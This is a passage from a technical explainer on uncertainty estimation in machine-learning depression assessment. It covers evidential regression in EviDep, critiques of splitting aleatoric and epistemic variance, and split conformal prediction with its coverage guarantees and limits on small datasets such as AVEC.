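A large σ² reduces the penalty for missing the recorded score but increases the logarithm, so the loss is lowest when σ² matches the typical squared error on similar recordings. For the 80-year-old, such a network could output a small variance just because its errors on clear recordings were small in training. Liu and colleagues compared EviDep with a baseline that uses a loss of this type. The baseline's intervals, which were meant to contain 90 per cent of the recorded scores, contained only 67 per cent on AVEC 2013 and 70 per cent on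 AVEC 2014.

An ensemble supplies the second term. Developers train several networks from different random starting values and measure how far their estimates differ. If each network also predicts a variance, the ensemble gives both terms. With invented figures for the two recordings:

| Recording | Estimates from five networks | Average predicted variance | Variance of the estimates | Total | SD |
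|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffled | 11, 12, 12, 12, 13 | 25 | 0.4 | 25.4 | 5.0 |
| Clear, unfamiliar speaker | 5, 9, 14, 14, 18 | 9 | 20.4 | 29.4 | 5.4 |

Both rows have an average estimate of 12 and similar totals. A clinic could ask the first person to record again, but a second recording of the 80-year-old would probably produce the same disagreement.

Five networks need about five times the computation of one. Monte Carlo dropout trains only one network but must run it many times on each recording, with random parts switched off.

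The spread of an ensemble's predictions does not directly measure epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* describes ensembles of 256 simple models, each with 60 parameters and only 20 training examples. The examples could not determine all 60 parameters, so the models kept part of their random starting values. Their disagreement about an unfamiliar case therefore depended on how widely the programmer had scattered those values. The disagreement equalled the correct epistemic variance at only one level of scatter, which nobody would have had a reason to choose in advance.

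### Evidential regression

Evidential regression aims to get both variances from one run of one network. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, introduced the version that EviDep uses. It starts from the same normal distribution for the score, which statisticians call a Gaussian likelihood, and adds a distribution over its two unknowns:

y ~ Normal(μ, σ²)

μ ~ Normal(γ, σ²/ν)

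σ² ~ Inverse-Gamma(α, β)

The last two lines together form a Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution. For each recording, the network outputs its four parameters:

- γ is the estimated score.
- ν expresses how firmly the mean is known, as a number of "virtual observations".
- α does the same for the variance, with 2α virtual observations.
- β sets the size of the noise.

The network outputs these counts, whereas in a textbook Bayesian analysis they would reflect real observations. Training therefore has to make them meaningful.

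The two variances follow from the four outputs:

aleatoric variance = E[σ²] = β / (α − 1)

epistemic variance = Var(μ) = β / (ν(α − 1))

The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by ν. Suppose the outputs for a recording are γ = 14, ν = 4, α = 5 and β = 32. The estimated PHQ-8 score is 14, the aleatoric variance is 32 ÷ (5 − 1) = 8 and the epistemic variance is 8 ÷ 4 = 2.

μ and σ² are never observed, so training can compare the outputs only with the recorded score. Averaging over all possible values of μ and σ² gives a Student-t distribution for that score, which resembles a normal distribution with heavier tails. Its centre is γ, its squared scale is β(1 + ν)/(να), and it has 2α degrees of freedom, which control how heavy the tails are. Its variance is the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic variances, which is 10 in the example, so the standard deviation is 3.2 points.

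The loss has two terms. The first is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the Student-t distribution assigns to the recorded score, where Γ is the gamma function and Ω = 2β(1 + ν):

L₁ = ½ log(π/ν) − α log Ω + (α + ½) log((y − γ)²ν + Ω) + log(Γ(α)/Γ(α + ½))

The second term penalises strong evidence for a wrong estimate:

L₂ = |y − γ| × (2ν + α)

Developers minimise L₁ + λL₂, where λ is a weight they choose. Amini and colleagues found that λ = 0 produced overconfident estimates and that a high λ inflated the uncertainty.

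Amini and colleagues compared the method with five-member ensembles and with dropout on nine standard datasets, none about depression. On all nine, its predicted distributions fitted the test data at least as well as the others did, within statistical error, and it ran roughly three to four times as fast. Dropout had smaller prediction errors on several datasets. In a separate test, they trained a network on points from a curve between −4 and 4. Its epistemic variance grew outside that range, as one would want for the 80-year-old.

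### EviDep's three branches

EviDep, by Liu and colleagues, applies evidential regression to voice and face together. It first splits each stream of features into faster and slower changes. It processes the faster ones with convolutional networks, which pick out local patterns, and the slower ones with transformers, which relate distant moments. On E-DAIC, the MAE rose from 3.72 to 4.27 points without this step, and to 4.10 when the researchers swapped the two kinds of network.

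EviDep then separates what the voice and face features have in common from what appears in only one of them. This produces three branches (shared, voice-only and face-only), each with its own γ, ν, α and β. During training, penalties push the voice and face versions of the shared information together and push the shared information away from the voice-only and face-only information. Another penalty ensures that the separated parts can still reproduce the original features.

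The last stage fuses the three sets of outputs. Each branch k gets a weight equal to its virtual observations, νₖ + 2αₖ, and the fused estimate is the weighted average of the three estimates. The other outputs combine as follows:

ν = Σνₖ

α = Σαₖ + 1

β = Σβₖ + ½ Σνₖ(γₖ − γ)²

The final term in β widens the uncertainty when the branches disagree. Suppose each branch has ν = 2, α = 3 and β = 40, so that each alone has an aleatoric variance of 20 and an epistemic variance of 10. Two invented sets of BDI-II estimates show the effect:

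| Branch estimates | Fused estimate | Fused β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20 | 20 | 120 | 13.3 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 10, 20, 30 | 20 | 320 | 35.6 | 5.9 | 6.4 |

Disagreement between the branches multiplies both variances by the same factor, because β appears in both formulas. The increase therefore does not show whether the branches disagree because of a bad recording or an unfamiliar speaker. The fused epistemic variance in the second row is lower than the 10 of each separate branch, even though their estimates range from minimal to severe symptoms. Adding up the virtual observations lowers the variance more than the disagreement raises it.

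Adding the observations makes sense only if the branches contribute separate evidence. If slowed speech affects both the sound and the lip movements, the system may count one sign twice. When Liu and colleagues stopped separating shared from private information, the epistemic variances clustered near zero even though the errors were larger. Separating the features reduces this problem but may not remove it, because all three branches learn from the same people and questionnaire scores and could make the same mistakes.

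Modelling uncertainty also improved EviDep's accuracy on E-DAIC. A version that output only a score had an MAE of 4.34. Adding the evidential outputs reduced it to 3.96, and fusion by evidence reduced it to 3.72. On AVEC 2014 the same steps made little difference (5.09, 5.07 and 5.02).

### Case 315_2

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with four AVEC recordings. In the one they label 315_2, the person's recorded BDI-II score was 34, which is in the severe band, and EviDep's estimate was 28.9, at the border between moderate and severe. The aleatoric variance was 6.1 and the epistemic variance 124.2, for a total of 130.3 and a standard deviation of about 11.4 points.

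Scores within one standard deviation of the estimate ranged from about 17 to 40, which included the mild, moderate and severe bands. The 90 per cent interval was 37.3 points wide, from roughly 10 to 48, and also included part of the minimal band. It contained the recorded score, but an interval that wide would contain most people's scores. A clinician could treat it as a warning against relying on the estimate, but not as a measurement of severity.

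Liu and colleagues attribute the high epistemic variance to the model having little evidence about severe cases of this kind. The formulas are consistent with that explanation, since 6.1 ÷ 124.2 gives a ν of about 0.05, or a twentieth of one virtual observation. Disagreement between the branches can have contributed only a little, because its term in β is multiplied by νₖ. Even if every branch had been 10 points from the fused estimate, it would account for at most about an eighth of either variance.

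### Tests of EviDep's uncertainty

Liu and colleagues tested whether higher estimated uncertainty accompanies larger errors by sorting the AVEC 2014 test recordings into quarters by uncertainty. The MAE rose with each quarter, from 2.12 points in the least uncertain to 7.07 in the most uncertain. The overall MAE was 5.02, so the two middle quarters must have averaged about 5.4.

They also drew a rejection curve, which shows how the error of the remaining estimates changes as the most uncertain ones are discarded. Discarding the most uncertain 80 per cent gave an MAE 3.05 points lower than discarding the same number at random. It was still 1.28 points higher than discarding those with the largest errors, which would require knowing the true errors. The remaining fifth therefore had an MAE of about 2. This is a large improvement, but it is based on a handful of people, since AVEC 2014 has only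 150 recordings in all and these are a fifth of its test set.

The researchers also tested the models on deliberately damaged features. On E-DAIC, they blanked out up to 90 per cent of the features at random. At 90 per cent, EviDep's MAE was 1.60 points lower than that of the version that output only a score. Both uncertainty estimates generally increased as the features got worse, including when the researchers added Gaussian noise (random values drawn from a normal distribution).

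The joint increase is reassuring about the total uncertainty but gives little evidence that the model separates the two kinds correctly. The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by ν, so the two rise together unless ν rises too. Random noise in the features is also much simpler than the faults in real recordings, where a change of microphone can shift every measurement in the same direction.

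EviDep's uncertainty might also just rise with the predicted severity. High scores are rarer in the training data, and systems like EviDep tend to underestimate them. Low scores leave less room for error, since an estimate of 3 can be at most 3 points too high. Error could therefore rise across the four groups, and the rejection curve could fall, even if the uncertainty depended only on the predicted score. Of the four illustrated cases, the only one with high uncertainty is also the severe one.

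The damaged-feature tests are some evidence against this explanation, because the same people's uncertainty rose while their recorded scores stayed the same. But damage can also change the estimated score. A more direct test would compare recordings with similar estimated scores and check whether the more uncertain ones still had larger errors. Another would compare discarding recordings by estimated severity with discarding them by EviDep's uncertainty, to see whether the latter worked better. Without such a comparison, the 2.12 and 7.07 do not show that the uncertainty adds information beyond the estimated score.

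Ranking errors correctly is also different from calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a developer multiplied all of EviDep's variances by four, the four groups and the rejection curve would stay the same, but every standard deviation would double and the intervals would be far too wide. A system that gave everyone the same interval could have the right coverage on average but could not rank estimates by reliability. Tellamekala and colleagues argue that a system needs both properties. Calibrated uncertainty indicates the likely size of an individual error, and correct ranking identifies the more reliable of two estimates.

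An earlier version of the *EviDep* paper describes the model's uncertainty estimates as well calibrated. Its intervals were meant to contain 90 per cent of recorded scores, but they contained 96.4 per cent on AVEC 2013 and 94.0 per cent on AVEC 2014. On both datasets, their average width was about 26 points on the 63-point scale. The excess coverage suggests that the intervals were wider than necessary, although too much coverage may be safer than too little.

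The excess width may be greatest where EviDep's estimated uncertainty is lowest. The other three illustrated cases had 90 per cent intervals between 20.8 and 22.1 points wide. With normal errors, intervals of that width imply an average error of about 5 points, more than twice the 2.12 in the least uncertain quarter. The three selected cases may not represent that quarter, so the comparison is only a reason to check. The later version of the paper leaves both calibration and tests under new recording conditions to future work. Adjusting the intervals using data from a separate set of people can correct their average coverage, as the next section explains.

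### The dispute over the two variances

Critics of evidential regression object mainly to the split between the two variances. The network has four outputs, but the Student-t distribution depends on only three quantities: γ, α and the combination β(1 + ν)/(να). Different values of ν and β can therefore give exactly the same prediction. The earlier example, with γ = 14 and α = 5, has many equivalents:

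| ν | β | Squared scale | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 10 |

All three rows give every possible questionnaire score the same probability, so L₁ cannot be used to choose between them, however many recorded scores the developers collect. Yet the first row attributes most of the uncertainty to the data, and the last attributes most of it to the model.

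The penalty L₂ does favour one row, but for the wrong reason. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) points out that training can reduce the penalty by lowering ν towards zero and adjusting β to keep the prediction unchanged. This would move all the variance into the epistemic column, whatever the data. In practice, training stops before this happens, and the method often gives plausible results.

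Their explanation is that the penalty lowers ν in proportion to the current error, so ν falls fastest for examples that the network fits badly at the start. As the fit improves, ν falls more slowly and settles. The final ν therefore partly reflects how hard an example was to fit early in training, and unfamiliar cases often resemble hard ones.

They tested this on 1,000 points from a curve with added noise, repeating the training 50 times. The noise had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere, but the method's aleatoric estimate peaked at about 0.7. The width of the Student-t distribution was close to 3, so the network had estimated the overall spread well but divided it wrongly between noise in the data and uncertainty in the model.

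If the same mechanism operates in depression data, uncertainty would rise with severity. Rare high scores lie far from the average, so they start with large errors and would end with a low ν. EviDep may be less prone to this because it phases in the evidential loss over the first 20 of 100 training rounds, when the largest errors have already begun to shrink.

Case 315_2 gives reason to doubt the split between epistemic and aleatoric variance. The interval widths of the three confident cases imply total variances of at least 40. Their epistemic variances were between 9.1 and 21.4, which leaves at least 18 for the aleatoric part. If the split is correct, these recordings, which EviDep scored accurately, were at least three times as noisy as the difficult case, 315_2, whose aleatoric variance was 6.1. That is possible, but an arbitrary division of the total variance would explain the figures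 equally well.

The fusion step constrains ν somewhat, because ν affects how much weight each branch gets and therefore the fused estimate. But the ambiguity remains, because nothing in the loss connects ν to how many similar people were in the training data.

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) makes a more general critique. It first defines the correct measure of the uncertainty that comes from having limited data. This is how much the predictions would vary if researchers repeatedly collected a new training set of the same size and trained an ordinary network on it. Researchers cannot do this with depression interviews, but they can in a simulation.

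Jürgens and colleagues did this 100 times for a simple classification problem and compared the results with those of evidential networks. The evidential estimates differed substantially from this reference, and changing the weight of the penalty over several orders of magnitude made little difference. They also trained 40 networks on one dataset with different starting values. With the type of loss that EviDep uses and no penalty, the outputs varied widely between networks. Adding a penalty made the outputs more consistent but not more correct.

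They describe the penalty as an "uncertainty budget" because its weight fixes the total epistemic uncertainty over the training examples, and training only affects how that total is distributed among them. They prove this for penalties that pull the outputs towards a fixed distribution. Amini and colleagues' penalty has a different form, so the budget result may not apply to EviDep. Their separate proof that different outputs can produce the same prediction does apply.

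Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, add that the epistemic uncertainty from a wide class of these methods would not disappear even with unlimited data. They argue that the methods work more like detectors of unfamiliar inputs, and that this explains their practical success. Recent papers repeat the warnings. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) uses evidential regression but acknowledges that parameter values that fit equally well can divide the uncertainty differently between data and model. The review *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that whether the epistemic part behaves like a true variance depends on the loss and the penalty.

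Even the method's critics accept that it is useful. Meinert and colleagues call it a heuristic but consider it "still highly valuable" when the only consequence of high uncertainty is that a person takes over. The exact number then matters little, provided the doubtful cases have the highest values. Jürgens and colleagues likewise think the method does well at spotting unfamiliar inputs because that task needs only a ranking. EviDep's results on AVEC 2014 fit this description.

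Researchers have also tried to repair the method. Meinert and colleagues propose using the width of the Student-t distribution as the aleatoric uncertainty and 1/√ν as the epistemic uncertainty. This worked better on their simulated data, but on a task of estimating distances in photographs, the new epistemic measure was less helpful than the old one. They concede they "cannot fundamentally fix the underlying issue". Shen and colleagues recommend adding a separate source of model uncertainty, which improves the results but reduces the method's computational advantage.

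A simpler fix, used in the physics study *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), is to remove the spare output by setting ν = 2α and to drop the penalty. That leaves three free outputs for three quantities, so each prediction can be split into data and model uncertainty in only one way. In tests with artificial noise of known shape, this version was about as precise as an ensemble, and its estimates of systematic uncertainty, the part that more training data would not remove, were well calibrated. The version with the penalty did significantly worse.

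This result answers the complaint that the method cannot be calibrated, but only partly answers the objection to the split between data and model uncertainty. Setting ν = 2α makes the split unique by assumption. The ratio of the two variances then depends only on α, which controls the tails of the predicted distribution, and there is no general reason why heavy tails should indicate a shortage of similar people in the training data. Nobody has shown that this fix works for depression scores, where the datasets are far smaller and the true noise is unknown.

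The total variance can therefore be trusted more than its two parts. Researchers can test the total by checking how often recorded scores fall inside the intervals it implies, and whether cases with higher variance have larger errors. They cannot test the parts this way, because comparing a prediction with a recorded score gives the size of the error but not its cause. For case 315_2, a clinic could reasonably act on the standard deviation of 11.4 by arranging a full assessment. The two parts of the variance, 6.1 and 124.2, would not justify concluding that the recording was good and a second one would be pointless.

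### Uncertainty used inside a system

Some depression and emotion systems estimate uncertainty without ever reporting it to a user. Cheong, Bangar and colleagues (2024), in *U-Fair*, use it to weight the training of a model that predicts the eight PHQ-8 answers and then classifies people as depressed or not. For each gender s and questionnaire item t, the training loss contains this term, where L is the ordinary prediction loss:

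L / σ² + log σ

The model learns a separate σ for each combination. An item with σ = 2 counts a quarter as much as one with σ = 1, so hard-to-predict answers influence training less. The logarithm stops σ from growing without limit. The model estimates σ separately for women and men because an item may be harder to predict in one group than in the other.

On DAIC-WOZ, the method classified 80 per cent of people correctly, against 82 per cent for a version that used the same σ for everyone on each item, but it identified 60 per cent of the depressed people, against 43 per cent. It also reduced one measure of unfairness. Depressed women were 1.46 times as likely as depressed men to be identified, down from 1.70 but still above the researchers' acceptable range of 0.80 to 1.20.

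U-Fair has 16 uncertainty values for the whole dataset, one for each combination of item and gender. They may show that a particular answer is hard to predict for men in general, but they are the same for a man with a muffled recording and a man with a clear one, so a clinician cannot use them to judge whether either man's prediction is reliable.

COLD Fusion, which recognises emotions rather than depression, estimates uncertainty separately for the voice and face in each recording and uses it to weight them. During training, a loss encourages the uncertainty to match the size of the errors and to rank voice and face correctly. When Tellamekala and colleagues digitally masked the faces in half of the test sequences, the system did about 17 per cent better than the best alternative fusion method. This is good evidence that it gave the masked faces less weight.

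However, weights can work well for fusion without being good measures of uncertainty. Fusion depends only on their relative sizes, so doubling every weight would leave a weighted average unchanged. A variance reported to a clinician has to be correct on the questionnaire's scale. EviDep uses its outputs for both purposes. The fall in MAE from 3.96 to 3.72 on E-DAIC supports using them for fusion, but their accuracy as uncertainty estimates needs a separate test on people whose scores were not used in training.

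## Prediction intervals and what calibration guarantees

A system's 90 per cent prediction intervals are calibrated if they contain 90 per cent of the recorded scores. A full probability distribution is calibrated if the same holds at every level, so that the 50 per cent intervals contain 50 per cent of the scores, the 80 per cent intervals contain 80 per cent, and so on.

Calibration is separate from accuracy because it depends on whether a system's intervals are wide enough for its errors. A system with an average error of 8 points can therefore be calibrated while one with an average error of 4 points is not. Calibrated intervals can also be uninformative. *Conformal Depression Prediction* (Li and Zhou, 2024) gives the extreme case of an interval from 0 to 63 on the BDI-II, which is always right but has no practical use because it contains every possible score.

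Even a narrower interval can be calibrated without using the recording. *AVEC 2013* (Valstar, Schuller and colleagues, 2013) reports a mean BDI-II score of 15.1 in the dataset's training recordings, with a standard deviation of 12.3. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 90 per cent of them would be 31 or lower, so developers could give everyone the interval from 0 to 31. The real distribution is skewed, so this figure is rough. Still, a 90 per cent interval on AVEC 2013 must be clearly narrower than 31 points to show that the face or voice contributes much.

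Researchers check a full predictive distribution by comparing stated with observed coverage at several levels. *Probabilistic Textual Time Series Depression Detection* (Schmidt, Ravan and Vlassov, 2025) reports this check for PTTSD, a model that estimates PHQ-8 scores from interview transcripts alone and can output a mean and a standard deviation after each utterance. If the predicted normal distributions are well calibrated, about 68 per cent of recorded scores should fall within one standard deviation of the mean. On DAIC-WOZ, 66.2 per cent did. For a version trained only to minimise squared error, the figure was 84.0 per cent, so its ranges were too wide. Averaged over all levels, the gap between stated and observed coverage was 2.2 percentage points for PTTSD and 6.8 for the squared-error version. These results are calculated over utterances, so participants who spoke more often count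 more towards them.

The PTTSD paper is less clear about whether the more uncertain estimates have larger errors. One appendix reports a correlation of 0.88 between stated uncertainty and error, while another reports −0.16 for what appears to be the same training method. A negative correlation would mean that estimates with lower stated uncertainty tend to have larger errors.

### Split conformal prediction

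Developers can correct poor coverage with conformal prediction, which turns the output of any model into intervals with a guaranteed average coverage. The most common version, split conformal prediction, holds some recordings back from training. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out four steps:

1. Train the model on one set of recordings.
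2. Use it to estimate the scores of n other recordings, called the calibration set, and compute each absolute error |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉. Here α is the share of misses the developers will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this error q.
4. Give each new person the interval from ŷ − q to ŷ + q.

Li and Zhou divided AVEC 2013 into 70 recordings for training, 30 for calibration and 50 for testing. For a 90 per cent interval, α is 0.1 and k is 0.9 × 31 = 27.9, rounded up to 28. Suppose the five largest calibration errors are 12.1, 13.2, 14.0, 16.5 and 21.3 points. The 28th smallest of the 30 errors is 14.0, so if the estimate for a new person is 17, the interval is 3 to 31.

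Calibration guarantees that a new person's recorded score falls inside the interval with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee holds if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change their joint distribution. Independent random draws from one population meet this condition.

To prove this, we sort the new person's error, which is still unknown, together with the 30 calibration errors. Under exchangeability, it is equally likely to take any of the 31 positions. The recorded score falls inside the interval when the new error is no larger than the 28th smallest calibration error, which happens when it takes one of the first 28 positions. The probability is therefore 28/31, or 90.3 per cent. Ties between errors can only increase it. In general, the probability is k/(n + 1), and rounding k up keeps this at or above 1 − α. *A Gentle Introduction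 to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains that, without ties, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The "+ 1" matters in small samples. Without it, a 90 per cent interval based on 30 errors would use the 27th smallest error, giving a coverage of only 27/31, or 87.1 per cent.

The proof does not depend on how good the model is. A poor model makes larger errors on the calibration data, which produce wider intervals. In *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 benchmark of retinal disease screening, some models' own prediction sets contained the right answer at most 0.2 per cent of the time, but conformal prediction still brought coverage close to the target. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the guarantee would hold even if the model's measure of error were random noise, although the resulting sets would be useless.

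A small calibration set limits the coverage developers can guarantee. With 30 recordings, a 95 per cent interval uses the 30th smallest error, which is the largest. A 99 per cent interval would need the 31st smallest, which does not exist, so the only interval with that guarantee is the whole scale from 0 to 63.

The basic procedure gives every recording the same margin, but developers can let the margin vary. If a model outputs a standard deviation for each recording, as EviDep does, they can divide each calibration recording's error by its standard deviation and take the k-th smallest ratio. If that ratio were 1.5, a recording with a standard deviation of 5 points would get a margin of 7.5, and case 315_2, with a standard deviation of 11.4, would get 17.1. This corrects the average coverage but doesn't change how the model ranks recordings by uncertainty.

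Another option is conformalized quantile regression, in which the model predicts a low and a high percentile of the score, such as the 5th and the 95th. For the 95th percentile, the training loss is 0.95 for every point by which the prediction is too low and 0.05 for every point by which it is too high. This loss is lowest when about 95 per cent of the training scores lie below the prediction. The conformal step then measures how far each calibration score lies outside the predicted range, with a negative distance for scores inside it. It moves both ends of the range outward by the k-th smallest of these distances, or inward if that distance is negative.

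### Variation between calibration sets

The guaranteed 90 per cent is an average over all the calibration sets that developers might have drawn, but they calibrate once and use the result for many patients. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) warns that an unlucky calibration set can make the intervals too narrow for every later patient.

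The size of this risk follows from a formula in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025). The true coverage C that results from one calibration set follows a beta distribution:

C ~ Beta(k, n − k + 1)

With 30 calibration recordings this is Beta(28, 3). Its mean is 28/31, or 90.3 per cent, and its standard deviation is √[28 × 3 / (31² × 32)], or 5.2 percentage points. The same formula gives these values for other sizes:

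| Calibration recordings | Error used for a 90% interval | SD of true coverage | Chance that true coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10th smallest | 8.3 points | 20% |
| 30 | 28th smallest | 5.2 points | 15% |
| 50 | 46th smallest | 4.1 points | 11% |
| 200 | 181st smallest | 2.1 points | under 2% |

Kladny and colleagues found the same pattern when they classified images of colon tissue. Of their ten-image calibration sets, 19 per cent gave a true coverage below 85 per cent, and the shortfall disappeared only when they used 200 images. Angelopoulos and Bates describe 500 cases as a moderate number for calibration, but each of the four main depression datasets has fewer than 500 recordings in total.

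Testing adds random variation. If the true coverage is 90 per cent, the share of 50 independent test recordings whose intervals contain the true score has a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points. Calibration and testing together give a standard deviation of about 6.6 points. A published coverage of 86 or 95 per cent on AVEC 2013 is therefore compatible with a method that achieves exactly 90 per cent on average.

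### Several recordings of one person

These calculations treat the 30 recordings as independent, but many AVEC recordings show the same people. *AVEC 2014* (Valstar, Schuller and colleagues, 2014) reports 84 people in 150 recordings. Of these people, 49 appear two or three times, in sessions two weeks apart, and account for 116 of the recordings.

Repeated recordings break ordinary exchangeability, because two errors for one person tend to be more alike than errors for two different people. Suppose a calibration set has ten recordings each of three people, and the model makes the same error in all of a person's recordings. A 90 per cent interval is set by the 28th smallest of the 30 errors, which is the largest of the three people's errors. A fourth person has a one-in-four chance of a larger error, so the average coverage is 75 per cent instead of 90.

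The loss is smaller when each person appears only twice. With 15 people and identical errors in each pair, average coverage would be 14/16, or 87.5 per cent, but the standard deviation of coverage would rise from 5.2 to 8.0 points. Errors in real pairs are similar but not identical, so the effect on AVEC should be weaker.

A more serious problem arises when recordings of the same person appear in both the training and calibration sets. The model may recognise the person's face and make unusually small errors on the calibration recordings, which makes the intervals too narrow for new people. A benchmark may not reveal this if its test set also includes people from the training set. The AVEC 2014 organisers kept all recordings from one session in the same partition, but they do not describe a rule for keeping different sessions with the same person together.

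Developers can restore the guarantee for new people by calibrating on people who were not in the training set, using one randomly chosen recording per person. This makes people the exchangeable units but leaves a smaller calibration set. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) makes it possible to use all the recordings by replacing ordinary exchangeability with a version for grouped data. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) explains that statisticians treat prediction for a new group separately from prediction of the next observation in a known group. In depression assessment, each person is a group, so the first task corresponds to screening someone new and the second to monitoring an existing patient.

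Exchangeability also fails when the new people come from a different population. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of kidney disease, found that prediction sets meant to contain the right answer for 90 per cent of patients did so for fewer than 30 per cent in a second cohort.

### Conformal Depression Prediction

Li and Zhou applied split conformal prediction to BDI-II estimates from facial video. They tested the basic method, which they call CDP, with two video networks, C3D and SlowFast. The networks' average errors were between 6.5 and 7.5 points, compared with about 5 for EviDep, which also uses the voice.

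They also developed an adaptive version, CDP-ACC, whose intervals depend on the estimate. It divides the scale into 14 bins, each 4.5 points wide, and sorts the calibration cases into them by estimated score. For each bin, it builds a histogram of the cases' recorded scores. It then looks for the shortest interval that contains about 90 per cent of the histogram, and uses that interval for every new person whose estimate falls in the bin. The interval can extend further above the estimate than below it, which helps where the network tends to estimate too low.

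| Network | Dataset | CDP coverage | CDP width | CDP-ACC coverage | CDP-ACC width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D | AVEC 2013 | 91.8% | 22.8 | 92.0% | 21.5 |
| C3D | AVEC 2014 | 91.5% | 27.5 | 93.7% | 20.2 |
| SlowFast | AVEC 2013 | 95.3% | 28.3 | 91.3% | 24.1 |
| SlowFast | AVEC 2014 | 93.9% | 26.3 | 92.2% | 23.3 |

The intervals were meant to contain the true score 90 per cent of the time, but before the conformal step the networks' own intervals did so much less often. Those built from predicted variances covered 67 to 77 per cent of scores. With C3D on AVEC 2013, quantile regression produced intervals 4.7 BDI-II points wide that covered 18 per cent. The conformal step raised coverage to 88 per cent by widening the intervals to 23.3 points.

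The coverage figures probably count short clips instead of people. If each of the 50 test videos counted once, coverage would be a multiple of 2 per cent. Most of these figures are not, although averaging over several runs could also explain that. An average AVEC 2013 video lasts 25 minutes and yields about 2,800 clips of 16 frames, all with the same BDI-II score. If the intervals cover 90 per cent of clips, they could miss a tenth of every person's clips or all the clips from a tenth of the people.

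CDP-ACC also departs from the conditions of the proof. Split conformal prediction requires developers to fix how they measure errors before they look at the calibration set, but CDP-ACC builds its histograms from the same calibration cases it uses to set the interval widths. Li and Zhou also used half the calibration set to choose the number of bins. Thirty recordings in 14 bins average about two per bin, however many clips each recording provides. The coverage in the table is therefore an experimental result, without the basic method's guarantee.

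The intervals are too wide to separate mild from severe depression for many people. An interval 21.5 points wide and centred on the estimate includes both 19, the highest mild score, and 29, the lowest severe one, whenever the estimate is between about 18 and 30. A 28-point interval includes both for estimates from 15 to 33. An interval that ignores the recording is roughly 31 points wide, which is not much wider than these.

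Li and Zhou give four examples, all with the C3D network:

| Recorded score | Estimate | CDP interval | CDP-ACC interval | Bands in the CDP-ACC interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (minimal) | 3.6 | 0–17.6 | 0–11 | Minimal |
| 14 (mild) | 16.6 | 2.6–30.6 | 4–26 | Minimal to moderate |
| 27 (moderate) | 17.5 | 3.5–31.5 | 11–33 | All four |
| 43 (severe) | 25.1 | 11.1–39.1 | 10–43 | All four |

The adaptive method is useful in the first case, where its interval covers only minimal symptoms. In the severe case, the CDP interval ends at 39.1 and misses the recorded score of 43, although Li and Zhou describe the intervals in these examples as valid. The CDP-ACC interval only just reaches 43, and it also includes scores in the minimal range.

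### Marginal and conditional coverage

Split conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, which is an average over everyone. Conditional coverage is a stronger property that requires 90 per cent for every kind of person. If X is the recording, Y the recorded score and C(X) the interval, the two requirements are:

Marginal: P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

Conditional: P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x

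Marginal coverage allows misses to fall entirely on one group. Suppose that a clinic assesses 1,000 people, of whom 100 are severely depressed, with a margin of 12 points:

| Group | People | Error | Scores inside the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not severely depressed | 900 | Always under 12 points | 900 |
| Severely depressed | 100 | Always over 12 points | 0 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | | 900 (90%) |

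A system can meet its 90 per cent coverage target even if its intervals miss the true score of every severely depressed person. Real systems are unlikely to fail so completely, but their bias towards the middle of the scale makes such misses more likely, and CDP puts the same margin around everyone's predicted score.

Li and Zhou calculated coverage separately for each BDI-II band on AVEC 2014 and reported the lowest of the four figures. For CDP this was 70 per cent with C3D and 81 per cent with SlowFast, and for CDP-ACC it was 90 and 84 per cent. CDP-ACC, the adaptive method, seems to spread its misses more evenly across the bands. But the 50 test videos average only about 12 per band, so one person's video can change a band's coverage by about 8 points, and the large improvement with C3D may reflect two or three people.

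No method can guarantee useful conditional coverage for every possible recording without further assumptions. Two people never produce exactly the same recording, so the calibration data contain no matching cases from which to learn the error for that input. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore recommends measuring how close a method comes to conditional coverage.

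Developers can guarantee coverage within a few broad groups by calibrating each group separately, but a 90 per cent guarantee needs at least nine calibration cases per group. With eight cases, the formula requires the ninth smallest error, but there are only eight errors. If developers divided the 30 AVEC 2013 calibration recordings into the four severity bands, at least one band would have seven or fewer recordings.

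If the severe band has too few cases to set a margin, the intervals would be almost useless. A new person's true band is unknown, so the procedure tests every possible score against the margin for that score's band. Without a margin for the severe band, it cannot exclude any score from 29 to 63. The guarantee for severely depressed people would still hold, but only because everyone's interval would include the whole severe range.

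### Fair Uncertainty Quantification

Coverage can also differ between women and men or between age groups. Li and Zhou (2025), in *Fair Uncertainty Quantification for Depression Prediction*, try to equalise it with a method called FUQ. For two groups, s₀ and s₁, they require:

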